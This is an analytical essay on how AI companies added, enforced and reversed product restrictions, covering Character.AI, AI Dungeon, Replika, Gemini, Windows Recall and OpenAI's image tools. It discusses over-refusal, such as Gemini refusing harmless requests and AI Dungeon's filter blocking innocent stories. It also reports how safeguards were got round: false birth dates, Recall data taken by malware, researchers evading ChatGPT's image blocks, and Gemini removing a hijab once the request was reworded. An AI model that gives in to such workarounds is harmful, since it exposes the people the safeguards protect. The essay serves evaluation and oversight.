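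Six weeks after the ban took effect, Kentucky's Attorney General alleged in a lawsuit against the company that the ban applied only to users who reported being under 18. According to the complaint, children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and there were other workarounds. If this is accurate, the age model was adding very little. But these are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they don't establish what share of minors got around the ban.

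Other evidence is weaker. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families from the Welsh government's education service, warns that the app has no age verification and that users can easily fake their age. It also describes the company as still "working to ban" minors from open-ended chat, so the warning may be older than the ban. Barrientos's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* claims that minors still reached predatory characters months after the company's promises, citing an Epstein chatbot that told an underage user that age was "just a social construct". A single exchange like this would be alarming, but it can't show how often the age check fails.

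Researchers could easily run a better test by opening a few hundred accounts with false adult birth dates, chatting as teenagers typically do, and counting how many accounts the company locked and how long it took. They would also need accounts that chatted as adults do, to measure how often the company locked out adults by mistake. No outside group appears to have published such a test.

Many teenagers were unhappy. In the week the ban took effect, Tom Jones reported their reaction in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Some probably moved to other chatbots, which take only a few minutes to install, but there are no reliable figures. The ban may not have made teenagers safer if they moved to an app with weaker safeguards.

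The ban still seemed to be in force in May 2026, six months after it began, and there is no sign that complaints from adults had made the company relax it. But nobody can say that it held without an independent measure of how often minors get past it.

### Late, or a real acceptance of responsibility

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, said he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). He called the ban a step in the right direction and hoped other companies would follow. His praise carries some weight because he opposes the company in court, but he gave it within a day of the announcement, before anybody could know how well the ban would work. He also said that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they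 had done.

Garcia was more sceptical and called the age check "meaningless without transparency" about how the company would do it. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project represents several of the plaintiffs, told Bloomberg Government that the product should have launched with age limits. In her view, the company had followed a familiar pattern of launching globally and making minimal changes after young people were harmed.

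The word "minimal" seems unfair, since the company removed its main feature for a tenth of its users. The complaint about timing is much harder to answer. The ban took effect more than three years after the app became public, thirteen months after Garcia's lawsuit, and seven months after Common Sense Media advised against the app for all minors. The company could have set a minimum age of 18 at launch without any new technology, even if it would have had trouble enforcing it.

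Nolan reported that Jain also objected that the ban did not change the design features that encourage emotional dependence, which adults can develop too. Jain added that the company had not addressed the possible psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young people already attached to a character. Users of the companion app Replika had a similar experience when its maker changed their chatbots. The four weeks of shrinking time limits may have softened the change a little.

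The company settled several of the families' lawsuits in 2026. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October after a settlement, according to Bryan Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

### Usage, revenue and bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure that lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". That phrase might cover the ban, but none of the accounts of the bankruptcy lists the ban as a cause.

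Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the company's failure but that, by its own account, the business was unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the main figures from the chief executive's statement to the court. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing power in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

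These figures limit how much the ban could have hurt the company financially. If minors had brought in 10% of revenue, matching their share of users, the company would have lost at most about $530,000 a month. Even if they had brought in half of its peak revenue, the company would still have been losing more than $5 million a month had it kept them. The ban also saved the computing power their chats had used. It could still have hurt the company indirectly, for example by making the app less attractive to advertisers who wanted to reach young people, a risk eMarketer raised at the time.

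The effect on usage is even less clear. The website had about 184 million visits a month around the time of the ban, according to Similarweb figures cited by Tom Jones, but there is no matching figure for later months. Barrientos gives 3.5 million daily users, while the company claimed more than 6 million in November 2025, but the two numbers may count different things. Losing a tenth of users would also be hard to reconcile with a fall that large, and the company had been adding advertisements and cutting costs, which could also have reduced usage.

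One of those cuts may have affected the guardrails. Bot Mutiny reports that, to save money, the company stopped developing its own large models and instead further trained models that other developers had released for anyone to download. Like OpenAI with each new ChatGPT model, the company would have had to repeat any safety training for teenagers after switching models. The ban did not depend on the model, so it could stay in place.

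### The auction

On 4 November the court approved rules for selling Character.AI, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, created on 13 November, made an opening offer of $10 million for the app and its user data. The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

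Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of that was in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove Disney's characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

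State attorneys general objected to the sale because of the private conversations it would transfer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions in October, and that the company's standard sale contract left out all of them. The states later asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and any models trained on it, from the sale. Bryan Jones points out that deleting a teenager's chats does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from them.

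In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company wrote that the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety standards and that the transfer would exclude under-18 users' accounts and data. The attorneys general count 2.1 million minors' accounts among 21 million American ones. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors. If a 15-year-old gave a false birth date and the age model did not detect this, the account and its chats would be transferred to the new owner as an adult's.

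## Replika and AI Dungeon: restricting what paying users came for

Character.AI's ban took open chat away from about a tenth of its users. Earlier restrictions at two other companies affected a far larger share of customers. In April 2021 the maker of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, added a filter against sexual content involving minors. In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Both companies backed down within months. AI Dungeon kept its rule but changed how it enforced it, and Replika gave the feature back to the people who had lost it.

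### AI Dungeon's filter

In AI Dungeon, the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. The start-up Latitude launched the game in late 2019, and it had more than a million players within about two months, according to Utah Business. OpenAI was its only supplier of models.

In early 2021 Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. According to its later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude raised the problem with OpenAI, which changed its content policy to forbid such material. Latitude agreed with the new rule, but OpenAI made it choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which blocked sex and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut the game down, so it rushed out its own filter.

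AI Dungeon's developer released a test version of its filter in April without telling players, Vice reported. The filter blocked many innocent stories. TechSpot gives the example "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", and another player got a warning for a line about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy". These examples suggest that the filter reacted to signs of youth whether or not the story was sexual.

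Even a carefully built filter would have struggled, because Latitude had promised to keep allowing consensual adult content and the filter had to separate permitted sex scenes from forbidden ones. According to a report archived by the AI Incident Database, this is difficult because the model had learned from billions of words from the web, some unsuitable for minors, and could write in many styles. A character's age may also come up only once in a long story, many turns before a sex scene.

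The penalties made these mistakes worse. The first version of the filter banned players automatically, including some who had done nothing wrong. To satisfy OpenAI, Latitude also had staff read players' stories. Some players who had written erotica about adults purely for themselves saw the staff reviews as an invasion of privacy.

AI Dungeon's model wrote some of the forbidden text itself. Community members found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt OpenAI's model to the game. Latitude removed that material and trained a new model, but then discovered that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data. The game therefore kept producing forbidden passages, and some players lost their accounts over them.

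Utah Business reported that AI Dungeon's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. The drop shows how angry players were, but not how many left or which part of the change they minded most.

### A different way to enforce the same rule

In August 2021 Latitude ended the staff review and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's announcement that its own models would handle any request that triggered OpenAI's filter. OpenAI no longer had to supply text for stories it objected to, and players could write anything that Latitude's policy allowed.

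Latitude later switched its main supplier and rebuilt the game so that it did not depend on any one supplier. A supplier can no longer force Latitude to produce a filter in a hurry. The drawback is that a supplier's safety rule now lasts only as long as Latitude chooses to keep that supplier.

The current filter checks what the model writes. According to AI Dungeon's guidebook, the game generates several possible replies to each input, so it can show the player another if one fails the filter. Suppose it generates three, and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of innocent replies. If the filter's errors are independent, it will block three innocent replies at once only once in 8,000 turns. But generating more replies can also let more forbidden ones through when a player has steered the story so firmly that every reply is forbidden. A filter that misses 2% of forbidden replies would let at least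 one of three through almost 6% of the time. Errors on similar replies probably aren't independent, so both effects should be smaller in practice.

AI Dungeon still prohibits sexual exploitation of children, but now enforces this rule without penalising players. Latitude encrypts stories and does not moderate unpublished ones. For published stories, AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines* also forbid other subjects, such as sexual violence. This approach addresses the complaints about privacy and wrongful bans, but it lets an adversarial user keep trying to get past the filter without risking their account. Latitude has also given up one way of finding out what its filter misses.

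Latitude's April 2021 filter did not hold, because false refusals forced the company to loosen it within four months. In 2023, Latitude wrote that players rarely had trouble with its filters any more. That suggests false refusals had become rare, but no outside test appears to have measured how often the filters missed content they were meant to block.

### Replika loses a feature and gets it back

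The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017 (Insurance Journal, *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million*, 2025). Users create a virtual companion and can talk to it as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. Basic conversation was free, but erotic role-play required a subscription. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists the price as $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. About half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions.

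In early February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data. It cited reports that minors could get sexually inappropriate content from the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

Luka added age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, without warning. Companions that had engaged in it now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why, or how long the change would last. Some wrote on Reddit about sudden sexual rejection and heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

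On 24 March, seven weeks later, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February return to their original companions, with erotic role-play included. The chief executive said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Users who joined later did not get this option. The cut-off date fits that explanation, since newer users had no earlier companion to lose. But the older users were also the most likely to want refunds, so Luka's motive could equally have been commercial.

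The Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka in May 2025. According to *AI*, its statement on the decision, Luka had no age checks on 2 February 2023, although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka had also failed to identify a legal basis for processing users' data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. The age checks it added later were still deficient in several respects. Luka's appeal was pending at the time, and the Garante had opened a new investigation into how the company trained its model.

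Boles (2026) writes in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Italy still bans Replika. The 2025 statement from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, doesn't mention a continuing ban, only an order to bring data processing into line with the law.

Removing erotic role-play addressed these complaints poorly. It took a paid feature away from adults in countries where the Garante has no authority, and it did nothing to identify which users were children.

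### How users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Reddit forums about Replika, all from January and February 2023. They used one language model to classify the posts as positive, negative or neutral, and another to identify emotions such as anger and sadness.

Posts on the forums rose from 93 a day before 3 February to 374 a day afterwards, and negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. To check for a seasonal pattern, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by one point in 2022. It also fell, by four points, after a different Replika update in June 2023, so users were not hostile to every change.

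Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, or from 0.1% of all posts to 3.3%. Posts with terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65%. Part of the increase in mental health posts came from there being three times as many posts after the update, but their share still rose fivefold.

Software can misread such posts, so the researchers also read some of them. Of 100 posts the model had classed as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the user's companion. In a second set of 100, about serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, though 32 attributed them to changes in Replika. These readings show that some users were distressed, but that the automated counts are rough.

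An expanded version of the study, covering 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT, has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Boles reports that the share of negative posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38% after the removal. The earlier version's daily averages imply a rise from about 25% to 38%. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, because the two versions differ on how many posts were negative before the removal. For ChatGPT, the negative share rose from 20% to 33% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored three days later.

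People who post on Reddit are probably more attached to the app than the average customer, and they read one another's posts, so a few very upset users can influence what others write. Researchers also can't diagnose users from their posts. De Freitas told Boles that the effects might partly reflect who these users are, for example people with fewer offline friends, but suspected that the apps' design also contributes.

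The researchers' surveys help explain why the change hurt so much. In one, 101 Replika users rated their companion above a close friend but below a close family member for closeness, support and satisfaction. In another, 120 users rated how much they would mourn permanently losing various things on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both samples came from Replika communities, and the company's chief executive helped recruit the second.

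To test whether a change in a companion's behaviour could cause this sort of reaction, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Users rated their mourning at 8 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it became cold and rejected them, and 39 if it did so but they could return to the old version. Luka's decision to restore the companions may therefore have helped, but it probably didn't undo all the harm. However, the participants only imagined the update, and the scenario was about coldness in general, not the removal of erotic role-play.

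Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for similar reactions elsewhere. They identified 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion, half of them at least partly for safety or compliance. For 19 of these, they analysed seven million Reddit posts and comments, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as the changes took effect. Expressions of stress and suicidal thoughts increased more when a company removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as intimate conversation or access to the companion itself.

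The overall increase is partly a result of how the researchers chose their cases. They included a change only if it removed a companion completely or drew a documented negative reaction. This is less of a problem for the comparison between kinds of change, because the complete losses all belong to the group with the larger increases and did not need a documented reaction to be included.

Users can feel such a loss even when they know they were talking to software. The researcher Jaime Banks interviewed users of Soulmate, another companion app, when it shut down. Scientific American reported that they knew their companions were not people, but told Banks that "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

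### What a perfect filter would have changed

Better technology would have affected the complaints about AI Dungeon and Replika very differently, even though the complaints look similar. If Latitude's filter had made no mistakes, it would have allowed the mention of the eight-year-old laptop, nobody would have lost an account unfairly, and staff would have had little reason to read private stories. Only players who wanted sexual stories about children would still have had a complaint, and Latitude was willing to lose them.

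Luka's paying users objected because the companion refused requests that the company now wanted it to refuse, so a perfect filter would not have helped. Some Reddit posts discussed ways around the filter, but closing those gaps would have made customers angrier. When a restricted use is a main reason people pay, a company can get its leak rate close to zero and still have to reverse the restriction. Sora's users were divided in a similar way, with some complaining that it blocked Dracula and others that it blocked Pikachu.

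The contrast is not exact. Some of Replika's free users, who had never had erotic role-play, reported that their companions' personalities had changed too, so the restriction also had unintended effects. Some of AI Dungeon's players may have disliked the rule itself but found it easier to complain about privacy. Most of what we know about AI Dungeon's problems comes from Latitude, which had an incentive to portray its customers as innocent.

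Outside pressure also affects whether a company can reverse a restriction. Latitude could not simply drop its filter in April 2021, because OpenAI could have cut off the game's only source of models. The Garante's threat to Luka concerned children and data protection, which left the company free to restore the feature for adults. Companies have less freedom to reverse a restriction when a law covers the whole market. China banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" in July 2026, and some users there have described an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

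Luka could have tried to keep erotic role-play for adults who proved their age. That would have addressed the danger to children more directly and taken less away from customers, but it would have required a much better age check than the company had. Instead, Luka restored the feature based on when users had joined. The Garante found that Replika did not check anyone's age when the users who qualified signed up, so any children among them could have got the feature back too, unless Luka checked their ages later.

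## Gemini's pictures of people and Windows Recall: withdrawn and rebuilt

Replika's longtime users got erotic role-play back after seven weeks. In 2024 two much larger companies withdrew features for longer and rebuilt them before bringing them back. For six months, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from making pictures of people because it had been drawing historical figures with the wrong ethnicity. After security researchers showed how easily malware could steal data from Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable record of the user's screen, Microsoft held the feature back for about ten months.

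### Google's diagnosis

Gemini had been able to make pictures of people for about three weeks when its images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers spread online. Many people were also angry that it apparently refused to draw white people, Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google paused the feature on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world who ask for football players may not want them all to look alike, but the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it misread as sensitive.

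Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, but a hypothetical example shows how it could go wrong. Suppose a product adds "of various ethnicities" to every request for pictures of people that doesn't mention ethnicity. This works well for football players, but a request for German soldiers in 1943 would get the same addition and produce a historically inaccurate picture. To avoid this, the product has to recognize when a request already implies what the people looked like, which is much harder than checking whether it mentions ethnicity.

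The adjustment was a corrective layer on an existing model, Imagen 2. Google had added it to avoid faults it had seen in earlier image generators, and Silicon UK's *Google Restarts Gemini AI’s Image Generation Of People* describes the result as an overcorrection to long-standing concerns about racial bias. If a measure against showing only one kind of person counts as a guardrail, Google designed this one before release and still applied it too broadly. The case therefore counts against the idea that early guardrails are better simply because they are early.

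Removing the adjustment and leaving the feature running would probably have brought back the faults the adjustment was meant to correct. Google also had no established earlier version of the feature to restore, whereas OpenAI had one when it rolled back GPT-4o.

### What changed in August 2024

Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported on 28 August that Google had announced the return of pictures of people. The pause had lasted just over six months, and it lasted longer for most users because paying subscribers who wrote in English got the feature first.

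Gemini now used a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* also mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets (collections of test requests) and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

Raghavan had already listed real people, violence and explicit sex among the things Google tuned the original feature to avoid, though Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* presents the rule on identifiable people as a new guardrail. These limits also don't help Gemini draw historical figures such as Vikings accurately. The evaluation sets are more relevant, because a set that included historical scenes and requests for people of a named ethnicity could have revealed both original faults before launch. Google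 did not say what its new sets contained or publish results from them.

PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator Is Coming to Gemini* (2024) reports that Imagen 3 rivalled Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E in the magazine's own tests. Those tests judged picture quality, not historical accuracy. The journalists who tested Gemini alongside Grok in 2026 checked how it handled real people. None of these tests shows whether Google fixed the fault that had caused the pause, or how often the rebuilt feature refused harmless requests.

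### Recall before its release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a selling point of its Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers with chips designed to run AI. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, reads any text in it and stores the results on the computer. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* gives the example of someone who looked at a red sofa online and can find the page again by searching for "sofa".

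Regulators were questioning Microsoft within two days, Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*. Security experts compared Recall to a keylogger, a program that secretly records what somebody types, Krebs (2024) reported. Microsoft replied that the snapshots never left the computer and that attackers who broke into it could not steal them.

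Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft threat analyst, showed that malware could steal Recall data. In a test quoted by Willison (2024), he ran a widely available data-stealing program on a machine protected by Microsoft's own security software. The software detected the program but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the program had stolen the Recall data. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that could extract Recall's unencrypted database. Copilot+ PCs do encrypt the whole disk, but that mainly protects the data if the laptop is stolen. Once the owner has signed in, other programs can read ordinary files.

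On 7 June Microsoft promised to leave Recall off by default, require a sign-in and add encryption before its release on 18 June. On 13 June it pulled Recall from that release. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) explains that it would go first to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows.

The general public never had the original Recall, so the new protections were guardrails added before release. But Microsoft designed them much as a company designs guardrails after launch, under public criticism and for a product it had already built.

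### The redesign

Microsoft described the new version that September in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Windows Insiders could try it late that year, as Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers* reported, and Copilot+ PC owners got it in April 2025.

| | Recall as announced in May 2024 | Recall as released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
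| Recording | On unless the user turned it off | Off unless the user turns it on; users can also remove it |
| Stored data | Other programs could read the database | Snapshots and search index encrypted |
| Viewing | No separate sign-in | Sign-in with Windows Hello, which expires after a time |
| Sensitive information | Users could exclude apps and websites | The same, plus a filter for passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers |

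The new Recall decrypts and searches snapshots inside an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of Windows can't read, even with an administrator's rights. A security chip protects the encryption keys. To search, users prove who they are through Windows Hello, with a face, a fingerprint or, as a fallback, a PIN. The enclave then releases only what they asked to see.

The encryption and the sign-in work the same way whether the screen shows a recipe or a bank statement, but the filter is harder to get right because it must recognise what is on the screen. Microsoft had its own security team attack the design for months and hired an outside firm to do the same.

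### The encryption held, but the sign-in can let malware in

In December 2024, Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tested the Insider version and tried to open the database and screenshot files directly, but failed. But after setting up face or fingerprint sign-in, he could get into Recall with just a four-digit PIN, even from another computer through the remote-access program TeamViewer. A thief or an abusive partner who knew the PIN could do the same.

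Hagenah examined Recall again in 2026 and called the enclave "rock solid" and the encryption sound. But the program that displays the timeline runs outside the enclave. Hagenah showed that malware without administrator rights could wait for the user to sign in and then collect the decrypted record through that program, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

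Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". This is a fair reading of the September 2024 document, in which Microsoft treats the display program as untrusted and accepts that the enclave must release whatever the user requests. Malware running under a user's account can often read the user's documents too, and few people would call that a flaw in the word processor. But Recall gathers a long history of activity in one place, including things the user never chose to save. Microsoft also claimed in the document that the sign-in's time limit restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with the user.

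Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) took the result as proof that Recall was still exploitable a year after the promised fix. That is true, but the redesign made the theft harder. The malware in Beaumont's test could take everything immediately, whereas Hagenah's method has to wait for the user to open Recall, though the wait would be short for somebody who searches it every day.

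Two smaller findings are harder to reconcile with Microsoft's reply. Without a Windows Hello sign-in, Hagenah could extract some screenshots and read some of the data about them, and could also delete Recall's data.

Some reports make the released version of Recall sound worse than it was. GeekWire (2026) dates Hagenah's first tool, and the remark that "nothing" was encrypted, to April 2025. But the tool came out in June 2024, so the remark describes the version that Microsoft withdrew.

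Making Recall optional also protects only the person who makes the choice. Somebody who sends a private message can't tell whether the recipient's computer is recording it. The messaging app Signal blocked Recall in May 2025, a month after Recall's release (Schneier, 2025, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*).

### The filter improved but still missed card numbers

Piltch also tested Recall's filter for sensitive information in December 2024. The filter left out the completed payment forms of two real online shops. But Recall still recorded a card number typed into a text file next to the words "Capital One Visa", a Social Security number in a loan application, and a web page Piltch had made that explicitly asked for a credit card number.

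Piltch ran similar tests for The Register in August 2025, four months after the general release. TechRadar's *Don't trust Windows 11's Recall feature?* reports that the filter did much better. It now skipped a home-made payment page, but only if the page had labels such as "enter payment info". It skipped a list of usernames and passwords only if the word "password" appeared in the file. On a bank's website, it hid the account number but recorded the balance and a list of deposits. It recognised a photograph of a passport, but not once another window covered part of it.

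Grok's keyword filters had a similar weakness, but Grok's users were trying to get past them. Recall's users want their filter to work, and it still missed sensitive information because people keep such information in many places and don't always label it.

Some of these mistakes look fixable. TechRadar argued that Recall should recognise a card number from its digits. That seems reasonable, because card numbers include a check digit that software can verify. About one random number in ten would also pass, however. Passwords have no such pattern, so a filter will always depend partly on the words around them.

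Piltch tried only a handful of cases and chose awkward ones, so the results do not give a leak rate. They are still the outside evidence closest to October 2025, when the released version had been out for six months, and they do not show that the filter held. False refusals are even harder to measure, because the user sees nothing when the filter wrongly skips a harmless page and may later assume that the search failed.

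The weakness in the sign-in makes the filter's misses matter more, because malware that reaches the decrypted record can steal any card number the filter missed.

Microsoft is now testing a design that mostly avoids this problem. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes an app that lets people search material they have chosen to save and does not automatically record their screens. This design would give up Recall's main purpose, which was to help users find things they hadn't thought to save. Microsoft may not have abandoned that idea, since a German financial news site reported in *Windows 11* (2026) that the company apparently plans to offer Recall more widely after some changes.

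### What the delays cost

Google withdrew only one part of Gemini's image generation, pictures of people, for six months. Users who wanted such pictures had to use a competitor such as Midjourney. If PetaPixel's tests are a good guide, Google had caught up on quality by the time the feature returned. Microsoft began selling its new computers without Recall, which it had promoted as exclusive to them, and delivered it ten months late.

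Both companies got bad press, but the withdrawals did not cause most of it. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that an Indian minister thought Gemini might have broken the country's IT laws, and that Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming". If Google had left the feature on, critics would have had new examples every day.

Delaying Recall helped Microsoft's reputation less than the company may have hoped. In April 2025, the month Microsoft released Recall, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned of "substantial and unacceptable" problems with it and urged the university's administrators to disable it. GeekWire also cites a report from January 2026 that Microsoft was rethinking the feature, and says that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it that April.

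Money is probably part of the reason Google and Microsoft could wait while they rebuilt these features. Google gets most of its revenue from Search and advertising, and Recall was one feature of Windows, with no subscription of its own. But money can't be the whole explanation, because the companies behind Grok had SpaceX's backing by June 2026 and still refused to suspend its image editor.

Timing probably mattered too, because few people had come to rely on either feature. Google withdrew Gemini's pictures of people three weeks after launch, and Microsoft withdrew Recall before releasing it to the public.

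Customers also had little use for the faults. Hardly anyone chose Gemini because it drew Black Nazi soldiers, and nobody wanted malware to be able to read Recall's data. Google and Microsoft could therefore remove the faults and later give customers most of what they had originally wanted. Luka could not do this because its customers were paying for what it had removed, and xAI would have found it harder because many Grok users wanted the pictures that caused the scandal.

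## Products whose restrictions were set before release

A rule set before launch can still be a bad one, as Gemini's pictures of people showed, so products that launched with strict restrictions need the same scrutiny as those restricted after launch.

An early example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI announced in April 2022. OpenAI admitted users gradually from a waiting list and banned them from uploading pictures with realistic faces. It had also removed explicit sexual and violent pictures from the training data.

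### What DALL-E 2's data filter removed

The Decoder reported that the filter removed about 5% of the training pictures, many of them harmless. OpenAI accepted this loss because it is much easier to train a model on more data later than to make it forget something. If a company removes too few pictures, its model can make what the company wanted to prevent, and the company must rely on other guardrails.

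OpenAI tested the filter by training two versions of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL-E 2, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced significantly less explicit material, but OpenAI also found that filtering had created or amplified biases towards certain demographic groups. According to a report archived by the AI Incident Database, the model now made fewer pictures of women in general.

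A filter for sexual content can unintentionally reduce women's share of the training data. Suppose the data contains 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and the filter removes 60 of the women and 20 of the men. Women's share of the remaining pictures falls from 50% to about 48%. The imbalance could arise because the web has more sexualised pictures of women, or because the classifier flags pictures of women too readily. OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training to offset the bias the filter had added. This did not address bias that was already in the data.

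OpenAI could measure this side effect only because it had trained an unfiltered model for comparison. With the filtered model alone, it would have seen few pictures of women and not known that the filter was partly responsible.

Other biases remained after launch. Requests for "a photo of a CEO" often produced stereotypes until OpenAI updated the product in the summer of 2022, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools. In the same round of changes, OpenAI made its filters more accurate and blocked uploads of images showing specific people, such as political figures. OpenAI was therefore still tightening some of DALL-E 2's rules while it gave more people access.

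### Looser rules for pictures of people

In September 2022 OpenAI lifted the ban on uploading faces, saying that its safety systems had improved, and later that month it dropped the waiting list. The ban had lasted about five months, so, like Sora's ban on photographs of people, it fell short of the six months needed to count as having held. OpenAI seems to have chosen to end both bans because users wanted harmless edits.

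OpenAI needed a new model, DALL-E 3, released in 2023, to correct the old data filter's mistakes. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women.

The largest change came in March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. DALL-E 3 had been designed to refuse requests for public figures by name, but the new generator could depict adult public figures who had not opted out. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company was moving from blanket refusals to more precise rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. OpenAI also acknowledged relaxing some limits on depicting adult bodies that year, according to the legal website Legal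 Service India.

*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025), citing a Wired investigation, reported that by December 2025 people were using both companies' tools to turn photographs of clothed women into fake bikini pictures, often without the women's consent. OpenAI's looser rules can't be the whole explanation, because Google's product had the same problem.

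A few weeks later, ChatGPT and Gemini refused every request when Reuters compared them with Grok. This is compatible with Wired's report, because the people Wired described were trading techniques on Reddit, while the Reuters reporters asked openly. The companies may also have tightened their filters in between. The January test showed that these products resisted plain requests, but it is little evidence of how they handle adversarial users.

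OpenAI's rules still prohibit sexual violence, intimate pictures of people who have not consented, sexual material involving children, and attempts to bypass the safeguards. In mid-2026, researchers reported that they could get ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. They had told OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. They believed that OpenAI then tried to block their method, but they easily got round the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. Events followed much the same sequence when companies added guardrails late, although OpenAI had filters in place from the start.

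Another test exposed a gap in what the rules cover. The Guardian gave several chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini first refused on the grounds that it could not alter a real person's appearance without consent, but it removed the hijab when the reporters asked it to make her look more "western".

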